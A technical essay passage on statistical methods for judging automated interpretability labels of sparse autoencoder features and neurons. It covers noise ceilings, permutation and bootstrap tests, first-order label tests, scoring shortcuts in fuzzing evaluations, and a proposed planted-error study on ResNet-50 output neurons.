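Psychologists have long used an attenuation formula to calculate how much unreliable measurements lower a correlation. If the feature RDM has reliability $R_F$ and the label RDM has reliability $R_L$, then

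$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_F R_L}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation there would be without noise. The highest possible observed value is the square root, when $r_{\text{true}}$ is 1. The formula assumes that the errors in the two tables are independent, and it is only approximate for Spearman's correlation.

Suppose the feature RDM has a reliability of 0.9 and the label RDM 0.5. The ceiling is √0.45, or about 0.67. A score of 0.42, the value Zhang and Wang found, would be about 63% of that maximum, which sounds much better than 0.42 out of 1. But the percentage depends heavily on how reliable the labels are:

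| Reliability of labels | Ceiling | 0.42 as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 47% |

These reliabilities are made up. Calculating a real ceiling for Zhang and Wang's result would require relabeling the same features several times and using the same selection of pairs.

The table also shows why the share of the ceiling can't replace the score. An explainer whose labels change completely from run to run has a low ceiling, so even a poor score can be a large share of it. A score of 0.30 with a label reliability of 0.25 is 63% of the ceiling, the same share as a score of 0.42 with a reliability of 0.5. The labels in the first case are clearly less useful, since anyone who reads a label sees the output of one run, noise included.

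### Mistakes that every run repeats

A noise ceiling measures how reproducible the labels are, and a wrong label can be perfectly reproducible. For example, the default Neuronpedia label for the feature that responds to Dart code was about web development. If one language model mislabels the strongest excerpts as web code, the next five may well do the same, and their agreement would raise the ceiling.

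Suppose 40% of the variance in a label RDM comes from what the features mean, 30% from errors that every run repeats and 30% from errors that differ between runs. Two runs would correlate at 0.70, and the ceiling against a noise-free feature RDM would be √0.70, or 0.84. But a feature RDM that followed the true meanings perfectly would score only √0.40, or 0.63. A researcher who saw 0.63 against a ceiling of 0.84 might conclude that the network's geometry doesn't follow meaning very well, when the whole gap came from the repeated label errors.

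The score could also reach 0.84 even though much of the content of the labels is wrong, if the repeated errors follow the network's geometry. For instance, the labels and the features might both reflect the style of the texts.

Using several explainers from different companies would expose some repeated errors, because models with different tendencies are less likely to make the same mistake. They would still share some errors, because they are trained on much of the same text and would usually be given the same excerpts.

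### What shuffled labels would score

The lower end of the range comes from a permutation test. *Representational similarity analysis*, the 2008 paper that introduced RSA, used one. The researcher randomly reassigns the same labels among the features, recalculates the match score, and repeats this many times. The resulting scores form the *permutation null*, and the p-value is the share of them that are at least as high as the score for the original labels.

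Four labels can be assigned to four features in 24 ways, so every assignment can be scored. The correct labels for the dog, cat, Python and JavaScript features score 0.486, and eight of the 24 assignments, including the correct one, score at least that high. The p-value is 8/24, or 0.33, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so the test gives no evidence that these labels are better than random ones, although all four are correct. Swapping the two programming labels gives the highest score of all and a p-value of 1/24, or 0.04, so that assignment passes the threshold even though two of its labels are wrong.

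Four items are too few for this test. Nili and colleagues point out that even six items have only 720 possible orders, and their software requires at least 20. With 2,000 features, nobody can try every order, so researchers use a random sample of *N* shuffles:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real assignment as one of the possibilities. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend at least 200 shuffles. With 200, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The test takes little compute because each shuffle only applies the same reordering to the rows and columns of the label RDM, so the researcher doesn't have to embed the labels again.

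### Why beating random labels proves little

With a large set of features, almost any labels that are somewhat related to their features will pass a significance test. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variance in a brain area "a very low bar" for a model. In their simulation, all but one of the candidate models were significantly related to the data, although several had very small correlations. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* attributes this to the similarities among the inputs, and warns against a "single-model-significance fallacy", in which researchers treat a significant result as evidence for the particular model they tested.

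A more demanding test would shuffle labels only among features on the same topic. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles of this kind when items come in groups, to keep the p-value valid. Here, the restriction also keeps every shuffled label on the right topic, so the real labels can score higher than the shuffled ones only if their details match the geometry too.

In the four-feature example, the labels can be arranged within topics in four ways, which score 0.943, 0.714, 0.714 and 0.486. The correct labels score lowest, so the p-value is 4/4, or 1. The match came entirely from the division into animals and code, and the finer distinctions, if anything, lowered it.

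### Two million pairs are not two million observations

A set of 2,000 features has 1,999,000 pairs. Typical statistical software would treat these pairs as independent observations and give a random correlation a standard error of about 1/√1,999,000, or 0.0007. By that calculation, a score of 0.005 would be seven standard errors above zero and highly significant.

Pairs that share a feature aren't independent, and each feature appears in 1,999 pairs. An unusual decoder direction tends to make all 1,999 of its distances large, and a vague label is moderately close to almost every other label.

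To see how much this matters, suppose a share $h_F$ of the variance in the feature RDM comes from some features being further than others from everything else, and a share $h_L$ of the variance in the label RDM comes from the same kind of difference between labels. With *n* features, the match scores of shuffled labels would then have a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{h_F\, h_L}{n}}$$

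If both shares are one half and *n* is 2,000, this is 0.011, about 16 times the naive standard error. A score of 0.005 would therefore be ordinary for random labels. The precision depends mainly on the number of features, not the number of pairs. A permutation test accounts for this automatically, because moving a label moves all of its distances together.

Even with all this, a score of 0.42 over 2,000 features is above chance. All this matters much more for small differences, such as whether an explainer that scores 0.43 is really better than one that scores 0.42.

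### Resampling features and runs

A permutation test can't show which of two explainers is better, because it simulates labels that are unrelated to the features. When both explainers' labels are related to the features, testing whether they match equally well requires knowing how much the scores would change with a different sample of features.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a score. To apply it to labels, a researcher draws 2,000 features at random from the original 2,000, with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher recalculates the score and repeats the process, perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the scores is the estimate. The researcher has to leave out pairs made up of a feature and its own copy, because their dissimilarity is zero in both tables, which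 would push the score up.

In neuroscience, the results also depend on which people took part, so a two-factor bootstrap resamples people and stimuli together. For labels, the two factors would be runs of the explainer and features. A simple version of this bootstrap overestimates the uncertainty because it counts random noise three times. Suppose the true variance of a score is 0.0007, with 0.0001 from the choice of runs, 0.0004 from the choice of features and 0.0002 from noise specific to each combination of the two. The simple version would give about 0.0011.

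| What the bootstrap resamples | What the estimate includes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Features only | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| Both, simple version | 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 | 11 |
| Both, corrected | 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 | 7 |

The correction combines the other three estimates so that the extra noise cancels. The full formula also adjusts for small samples. Without the correction, the standard error here would be 0.033 instead of 0.026, and a researcher would be more likely to miss a real difference.

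Ignoring the choice of items is a worse mistake. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes simulated experiments comparing two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli. Each experiment used a small sample of those stimuli. Tests that allowed only for differences between subjects often produced false positives, in which one model appeared better. The false positive rate grew with the number of subjects, reaching 60% with 40 subjects. Tests that also resampled the stimuli kept the rate below 5%.

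A researcher comparing explainers could easily make the same mistake. Running each explainer 40 times on the same 50 features would give a very precise estimate of which is better on those features, but a different 50 might reverse the result, and more runs wouldn't fix that. In the simulations based on neural networks, the corrected bootstrap was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. Most SAEs have far more than 40 features, but running an explainer 20 times over a large sample of them could be expensive.

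### When larger networks look more alike

Chance can also create a misleading trend across many comparisons. Gröger and colleagues tested this on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. Its evidence included similarity scores between vision and language models, which rose with the models' size.

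They found two ways in which size alone can raise such scores. One is width, meaning the number of dimensions in a network's activations. With a fixed number of inputs, some measures give higher scores to wider networks even if the networks have nothing in common. CKA is one of them. For two sets of *n* independent random vectors with $d_1$ and $d_2$ dimensions, its expected value is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1 d_2}{(d_1 + n)(d_2 + n)}}$$

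The other is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, and the highest random score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs. They take the score τ that only 5% of shuffles exceed and rescale the real score *s*, which has a maximum of 1:

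$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

If the reported score is the best over many pairs of layers, they also take the best over all those pairs in each shuffle.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. They compared CKA, which reflects the overall arrangement of the inputs, with a measure of how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity scores rose with the language models' capability:

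| Measure | Correlation with capability before correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA (version adjusted for small samples) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Most of the trend in overall similarity therefore disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. A version of CKA sensitive to small distances showed no agreement beyond chance, so the networks agreed on *which* inputs were close but not on exactly *how* close. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods rather than a shared overall geometry.

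All 204 pairs of models passed the permutation test on both kinds of measure. The difference appeared only in the size of the corrected scores, so a test for agreement above chance would not have detected it.

### What this suggests for labels

The problem with width mostly doesn't affect the match score. Gröger and colleagues found that RSA with Spearman's correlation was an exception, scoring close to zero for unrelated data at any width. The problem does affect the whitened cosine, which is equivalent to linear CKA under simple assumptions. For 2,000 features from Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, and label embeddings with 384 dimensions, the formula above would give 0.29 if both sets of vectors were random. With only 500 features, it would give 0.60. Real vectors vary more in some directions than in others, so the actual chance scores would be lower, but a researcher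 using this measure would still have to compare the score with the one from shuffled labels.

Picking the best of the 48 combinations of distances, embedding models and statistics inflates a match score. With 50 features and the same assumptions about variance as before, scores from shuffled labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the best of 48 independent scores would average about 0.16 by chance. With 2,000 features, that average would be about 0.025. The inflation would be smaller in practice because the 48 scores would be strongly related. To measure it, the researcher can calculate all 48 scores for each shuffle and keep the highest.

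The result on neighbourhoods suggests another way to score labels. For each feature, one could list the ten features with the closest decoder directions and the ten with the most similar labels, then count the features that appear in both lists. With 2,000 features and random labels, the two lists would share on average 10/1,999 of their entries, or 0.5%. This score would ignore the near-arbitrary order of distant pairs, such as whether cats are closer to Python or to JavaScript.

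The evidence for counting shared nearest neighbours is indirect, because Gröger and colleagues compared networks by their responses to inputs and didn't test labels. Repeated labels would also be a problem. If 100 features all have the label "plural nouns", their ten nearest neighbours by label would have to be chosen arbitrarily. Like the match score, the count would barely change if two close neighbours swapped labels. And if a network trained on images and one trained on text can have similar neighbourhoods, such similarity may arise easily between any two systems that learned about the same world.

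## Tests that check labels one at a time

Even a match score close to its ceiling doesn't show which labels are right. First-order tests address this by comparing each label with its own feature's behaviour. Researchers already run such tests routinely, so a second-order comparison is only worth adding if it catches errors that those tests miss.

### Predicting which texts activate the feature

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built open software for the most common kind of test. In one version, *detection*, a language model judge reads a label and a short text, then answers whether the text activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge answers whether they fit the label. In *simulation*, an older method, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token,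 and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted their texts. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings (Spearman correlation 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

In the four-feature example, detection would easily catch a swap between the animal labels and the programming labels. If the dog-breed feature is labeled "Python errors", the judge will reject nearly every text that activates the feature. Detection should also catch a swap of "dog breeds" and "cats", because most texts about spaniels don't mention cats. A swap of "Python errors" and "JavaScript syntax" is harder to catch, because the judge may not be able to tell which language a short excerpt is from.

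Detection is much worse at catching labels that are too broad. Suppose the dog-breed feature has the label "pets", and the test uses 100 activating texts and 100 random ones. If one random text is about a pet, the judge accepts it along with all the activating texts, and the accuracy is 99.5%. If the random texts are replaced with 100 texts about cats, the judge accepts all 200 and the accuracy is 50%.

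McCann proposes a *discrimination score* that uses such comparisons for every feature. The tested feature's neighbours are the features most often active on the same texts. The judge sees pairs of texts, one that activates only the tested feature and one that activates only a neighbour. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as ordinary detection. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also found that labels tend to be too broad. To expose this, they looked for non-activating sentences that were close in meaning to activating ones.

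### Writing new texts from the label

A researcher can also start from the label. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) has a language model write texts that should activate the feature, according to its label, and texts that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first set. He et al. used a stricter version, which counts only texts that activate the feature above half its recorded maximum.

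This test would reject the label "Python errors" for the dog-breed feature, because texts about Python errors would leave the feature inactive. It would usually reject "cats" as well, unless the texts compare cats with dogs. The label "pets" might pass the lenient version. If four out of ten texts about pets mention a dog breed, the feature's average activation will be higher on those ten texts than on the neutral texts. In the strict version, the same label would score at most 40%.

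A label that is too narrow, such as "poodles", would pass even the strict version. Detection would reveal this error if the activating texts covered many breeds, because the judge would reject texts about spaniels as not matching the label.

### Changing the feature

Neither of these tests shows how a feature affects the network's output. To test that, researchers hold the feature at a high value while the network writes, then check whether the text fits the label. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, they also produce text with a different feature held high, and a judge must use the label to identify which text was produced with the labeled feature held high.

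Suppose turning up the dog-breed feature makes the network write about dogs. The label "Python errors" would then fail whenever the other text was about code. The label "cats" would fail if the other text was about cats, but it would wrongly pass if the other text was about JavaScript, because text about dogs fits "cats" better.

A label can correctly describe the texts that activate a feature and still fail a test of the feature's effects on the output. Paulo and colleagues found the reverse problem in a feature of Gemma-2-9B. Turning the feature up produced words about reputation, but no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. They also wrote one set of labels from activating texts and another from effects on the output. Features that scored well on fuzzing tended to score slightly worse on the test of effects.

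A researcher may not notice that the labels of two close neighbours have been swapped unless they test each feature against its neighbours. Such swaps also barely change the match score, so a researcher who combines a match score with detection on random texts could miss these errors with both methods. Decoder directions can still help by identifying which neighbours to use in the first-order tests.

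### How good scores can mislead

The results also depend on the formula that turns a judge's answers into a score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such formulas on vision and language models in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They began with a record of which inputs fitted a correct label. They imitated a label that is too narrow by deleting half of the matches at random, and one that is too broad by adding as many false matches as there were true ones. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases.

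| Score | Fell for narrow labels | Fell for broad labels | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Pearson, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Pearson, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

The two middle columns give the share of neurons for which the score fell noticeably. For the last column, the team scored many correct and wrong labels on units with known meanings. The value in that column would be 1 if every correct label outscored every wrong one, and close to 0 if the scores were random. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests. Accuracy did badly because most labels fit few inputs. If a label fits one input in a thousand, doubling its matches changes only 0.1% of the answers.

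Rare features make it hard to choose a fair sample. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of texts will probably contain neither, so researchers can't use it to test any label for this feature. They often add the feature's strongest examples, but then the Pearson correlation often doesn't fall when a label is too broad (see the fourth row of the table).

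Two different labels can also get similar scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) labelled a feature of Pythia-160M using four collections of text. The label written from computer code was about computer viruses, and the others were about biological pathogens. The simulation scores stayed fairly stable, and the paper suggests that the feature represents a broader idea of infection. If so, each label is partly right, but a reader could not tell from the scores alone what it leaves out.

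High scores don't require a trained SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with a fully trained SAE on four common measures.

### Scoring labels without reading them

A scorer can sometimes do well on these tests without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The software behind those runs marks only tokens with at least 30% of the text's peak activation in an activating text, but in a non-activating text it marks as many tokens as are active at *any* strength in the average activating text. Non-activating texts therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9 for activating texts.

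Chen tested a rule that only counts the marks and ignores both the label and the words. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating texts and on non-activating texts, was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen had supplied the rule with the number of marks in the non-activating texts, which is a considerable advantage. But a rule without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A small set of runs on Gemma features gave inconclusive results for rules without this information.

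Simulation had a similar shortcut. Neuronpedia cuts its stored excerpts so that the strongest activation is usually in the middle, and 91.3% of the activating examples peaked there. Predicting activity only on the middle token gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

The language models may not have taken the shortcuts. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing texts so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, and the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. The score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001. The other original judge was no longer available. On the old texts, it had accepted activating examples less often when the middle token was unmarked, so it may have relied on that cue.

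Chen also cut new excerpts with the peak at a random position. A commercial model called Jev predicted the activations in these excerpts with an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the labels. Jev's scores on the old and new excerpts ranked 49 features in a fairly similar order (Spearman correlation 0.732). Chen found no proof that the shortcuts had distorted the ranking, but the test was weak. When Chen planted a similar cue for half of the features, the test failed to detect it in all 200 attempts.

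Chen recommends reporting the score of the best label-free rule next to every score. Input-only labels serve the same purpose in a second-order comparison, because they show how much of the score can be obtained without the information that is supposed to produce it.

Of the three researchers who used the diagnostic tool built by Kim and colleagues, only one consulted the interpretability scores, and the scores never changed that researcher's judgment of a label.

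### Beyond the strongest English examples

A label can pass fair tests on ordinary English text and still fail on other text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text from one alphabet to the other without changing the words. Karne took 300 sentences, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for each version, making 3,600 texts in total. Native speakers checked the paraphrases.

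Karne used labels from Neuronpedia that Claude Sonnet had written for SAE features of Gemma-3-27B. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those with labels about content, such as "diseases and conditions". If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The table shows how often the features were inactive on the Serbian sentence.

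| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as English paraphrases. This comparison is somewhat biased against Serbian, because Karne chose features that were active on English and Russian. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, and its miss rate at layer 53 was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature active only on an earlier token counted as a miss, which may have inflated all the rates.

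Paraphrasing the Serbian sentences changed the miss rates by only 1 to 3 percentage points, much less than changing the language did. Labels from Google's Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same results as Claude's, which suggests that the features' uneven coverage, rather than one explainer's wording, caused the misses. Still, someone who relied on the label "Olympic athletes" to monitor Serbian text would be misled. A match score can't reveal this problem, because neither the decoder directions nor the label embeddings depend on whether the feature is active on Serbian sentences.

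Human ratings often have a similar weakness. Studies usually show people the images that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so a label as broad as "animals" can score very well. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how well each label correlates with a neuron's activations over a whole collection of images.

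Having three people rate every image would have cost about $600 per label. The team therefore showed raters mainly images that strongly activated the neuron and that SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored as likely to fit the label. They gave less weight to the kinds of images they had oversampled, so that the estimate still applied to the whole collection. This cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30.

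Raters were also wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 images out of 50,000 fit a label, a single rater with that error rate would correctly accept about 44 of them and wrongly accept about 6,500 others. The team combined ratings using Bayes' rule, with SigLIP's estimate of how likely each image was to fit the label as the starting probability. This cut the cost by about another factor of five. The whole study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $720.

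In a comparison of five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision networks, Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, at 0.195. Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai and colleagues, averaged 0.120.

The team suggests that methods like this one produce overly specific labels because they use only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Linear Explanations may have had an advantage because it uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP also helped to select the images. But it still came first when the team combined the ratings without using SigLIP.

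### Units with known meanings

All these tests need checking too, and units with known meanings provide one way to do it. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) used the output neurons of ResNet-50 this way in *CLIP-Dissect*, as Bai and colleagues did later. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score how well each candidate word fits each image in a set, then picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations on the same images.

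The method named 95.0% of the neurons correctly when the candidates were the 1,000 category names and the images came from the same source as the network's training data. It did much worse with images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs that includes no dogs, but still found the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons.

Output neurons are useful because a researcher can give them wrong labels and know exactly which ones are wrong. They are somewhat atypical, though, because training assigns each one a named category, whereas nobody chooses what an SAE feature should represent. The category name also describes only what the neuron is supposed to detect, and a neuron for a kind of fish might respond partly to water.

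### A proposed study with planted errors

Output neurons could show directly how much a match score reveals about labels. The following design is a proposal. Each of ResNet-50's 1,000 output neurons has 2,048 incoming weights, so the cosines between these weight vectors can supply the feature RDM. Text embeddings of the category names supply the label RDM. The researcher then plants errors of one kind at a time:

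- **Random errors:** shuffle the labels of randomly chosen neurons.
- **Near-neighbour errors:** exchange labels between very similar categories, such as Norfolk terrier and Norwich terrier.
- **Whole-topic exchanges:** exchange the labels of two groups while preserving the similarities within each as far as possible. For example, the 59 bird species could trade labels with 59 of the dog breeds, which would make 11.8% of all the labels wrong.

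The researcher would raise the share of wrong labels in steps from 1% to perhaps 40%, repeat each step many times, and record the match score and the first-order scores each time. The researcher should run the detection test once with random comparison images and once with images of neighbouring categories. An image generator could supply new pictures for each label. Turning up an output neuron simply makes its category more likely, so the test of effects would need other units, such as directions that researchers have trained to detect named concepts in a language model.

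If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, the match score should fall by about 36%, because a pair counts only if both its labels are right. The average first-order score should fall by about 20%, if wrong labels score no better than chance. The match score is more sensitive to random errors in relative terms, but it doesn't identify the wrong labels. Near-neighbour errors should barely affect the match score, and they should affect detection mainly when the comparison images come from neighbouring categories. The effect of whole-topic exchanges on the match score is hardest to predict, because it depends on how similar the groups' internal structures are.

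Someone who doesn't know the clean score can notice an error only if it pushes the match score below the range that correct sets of labels produce. The study should therefore also measure that range, using synonyms, short definitions, and several embedding models and networks.

The view that a match supports the labels would be best supported if all three kinds of error pushed the score below the range for correct labels at modest error rates, such as 10%, and if the match score and the first-order scores fell together. On the narrower view, correct labels will rarely score low, but sets with many near-neighbour errors or whole-topic exchanges will often score as high as correct ones. A low score would then suggest errors, but a high score would be only weak evidence that the labels are correct. The sceptical view would be best supported if sets with mostly wrong labels regularly scored within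 the range for correct labels. Its case would be stronger still if some correct sets scored as low as heavily shuffled ones, because then even a mismatch would be poor evidence of errors.

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes that explainers make, but CLIP-Dissect offers an easy way to study the real ones. Oikarinen and Weng tried four ways of measuring agreement on each of four collections of images, which gave 16 sets of labels for the same 1,000 neurons. The share of correct labels ranged from 5.7% to 95.4% across the sets. Computing a match score for each set would show how closely the score follows the share of correct labels.

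No published study appears to have tracked a match score while planting errors in this way. The closest precedent is by Oikarinen and colleagues, who tested 18 scoring formulas, all first-order. They altered the matches for correct labels and compared right and wrong labels on output neurons.
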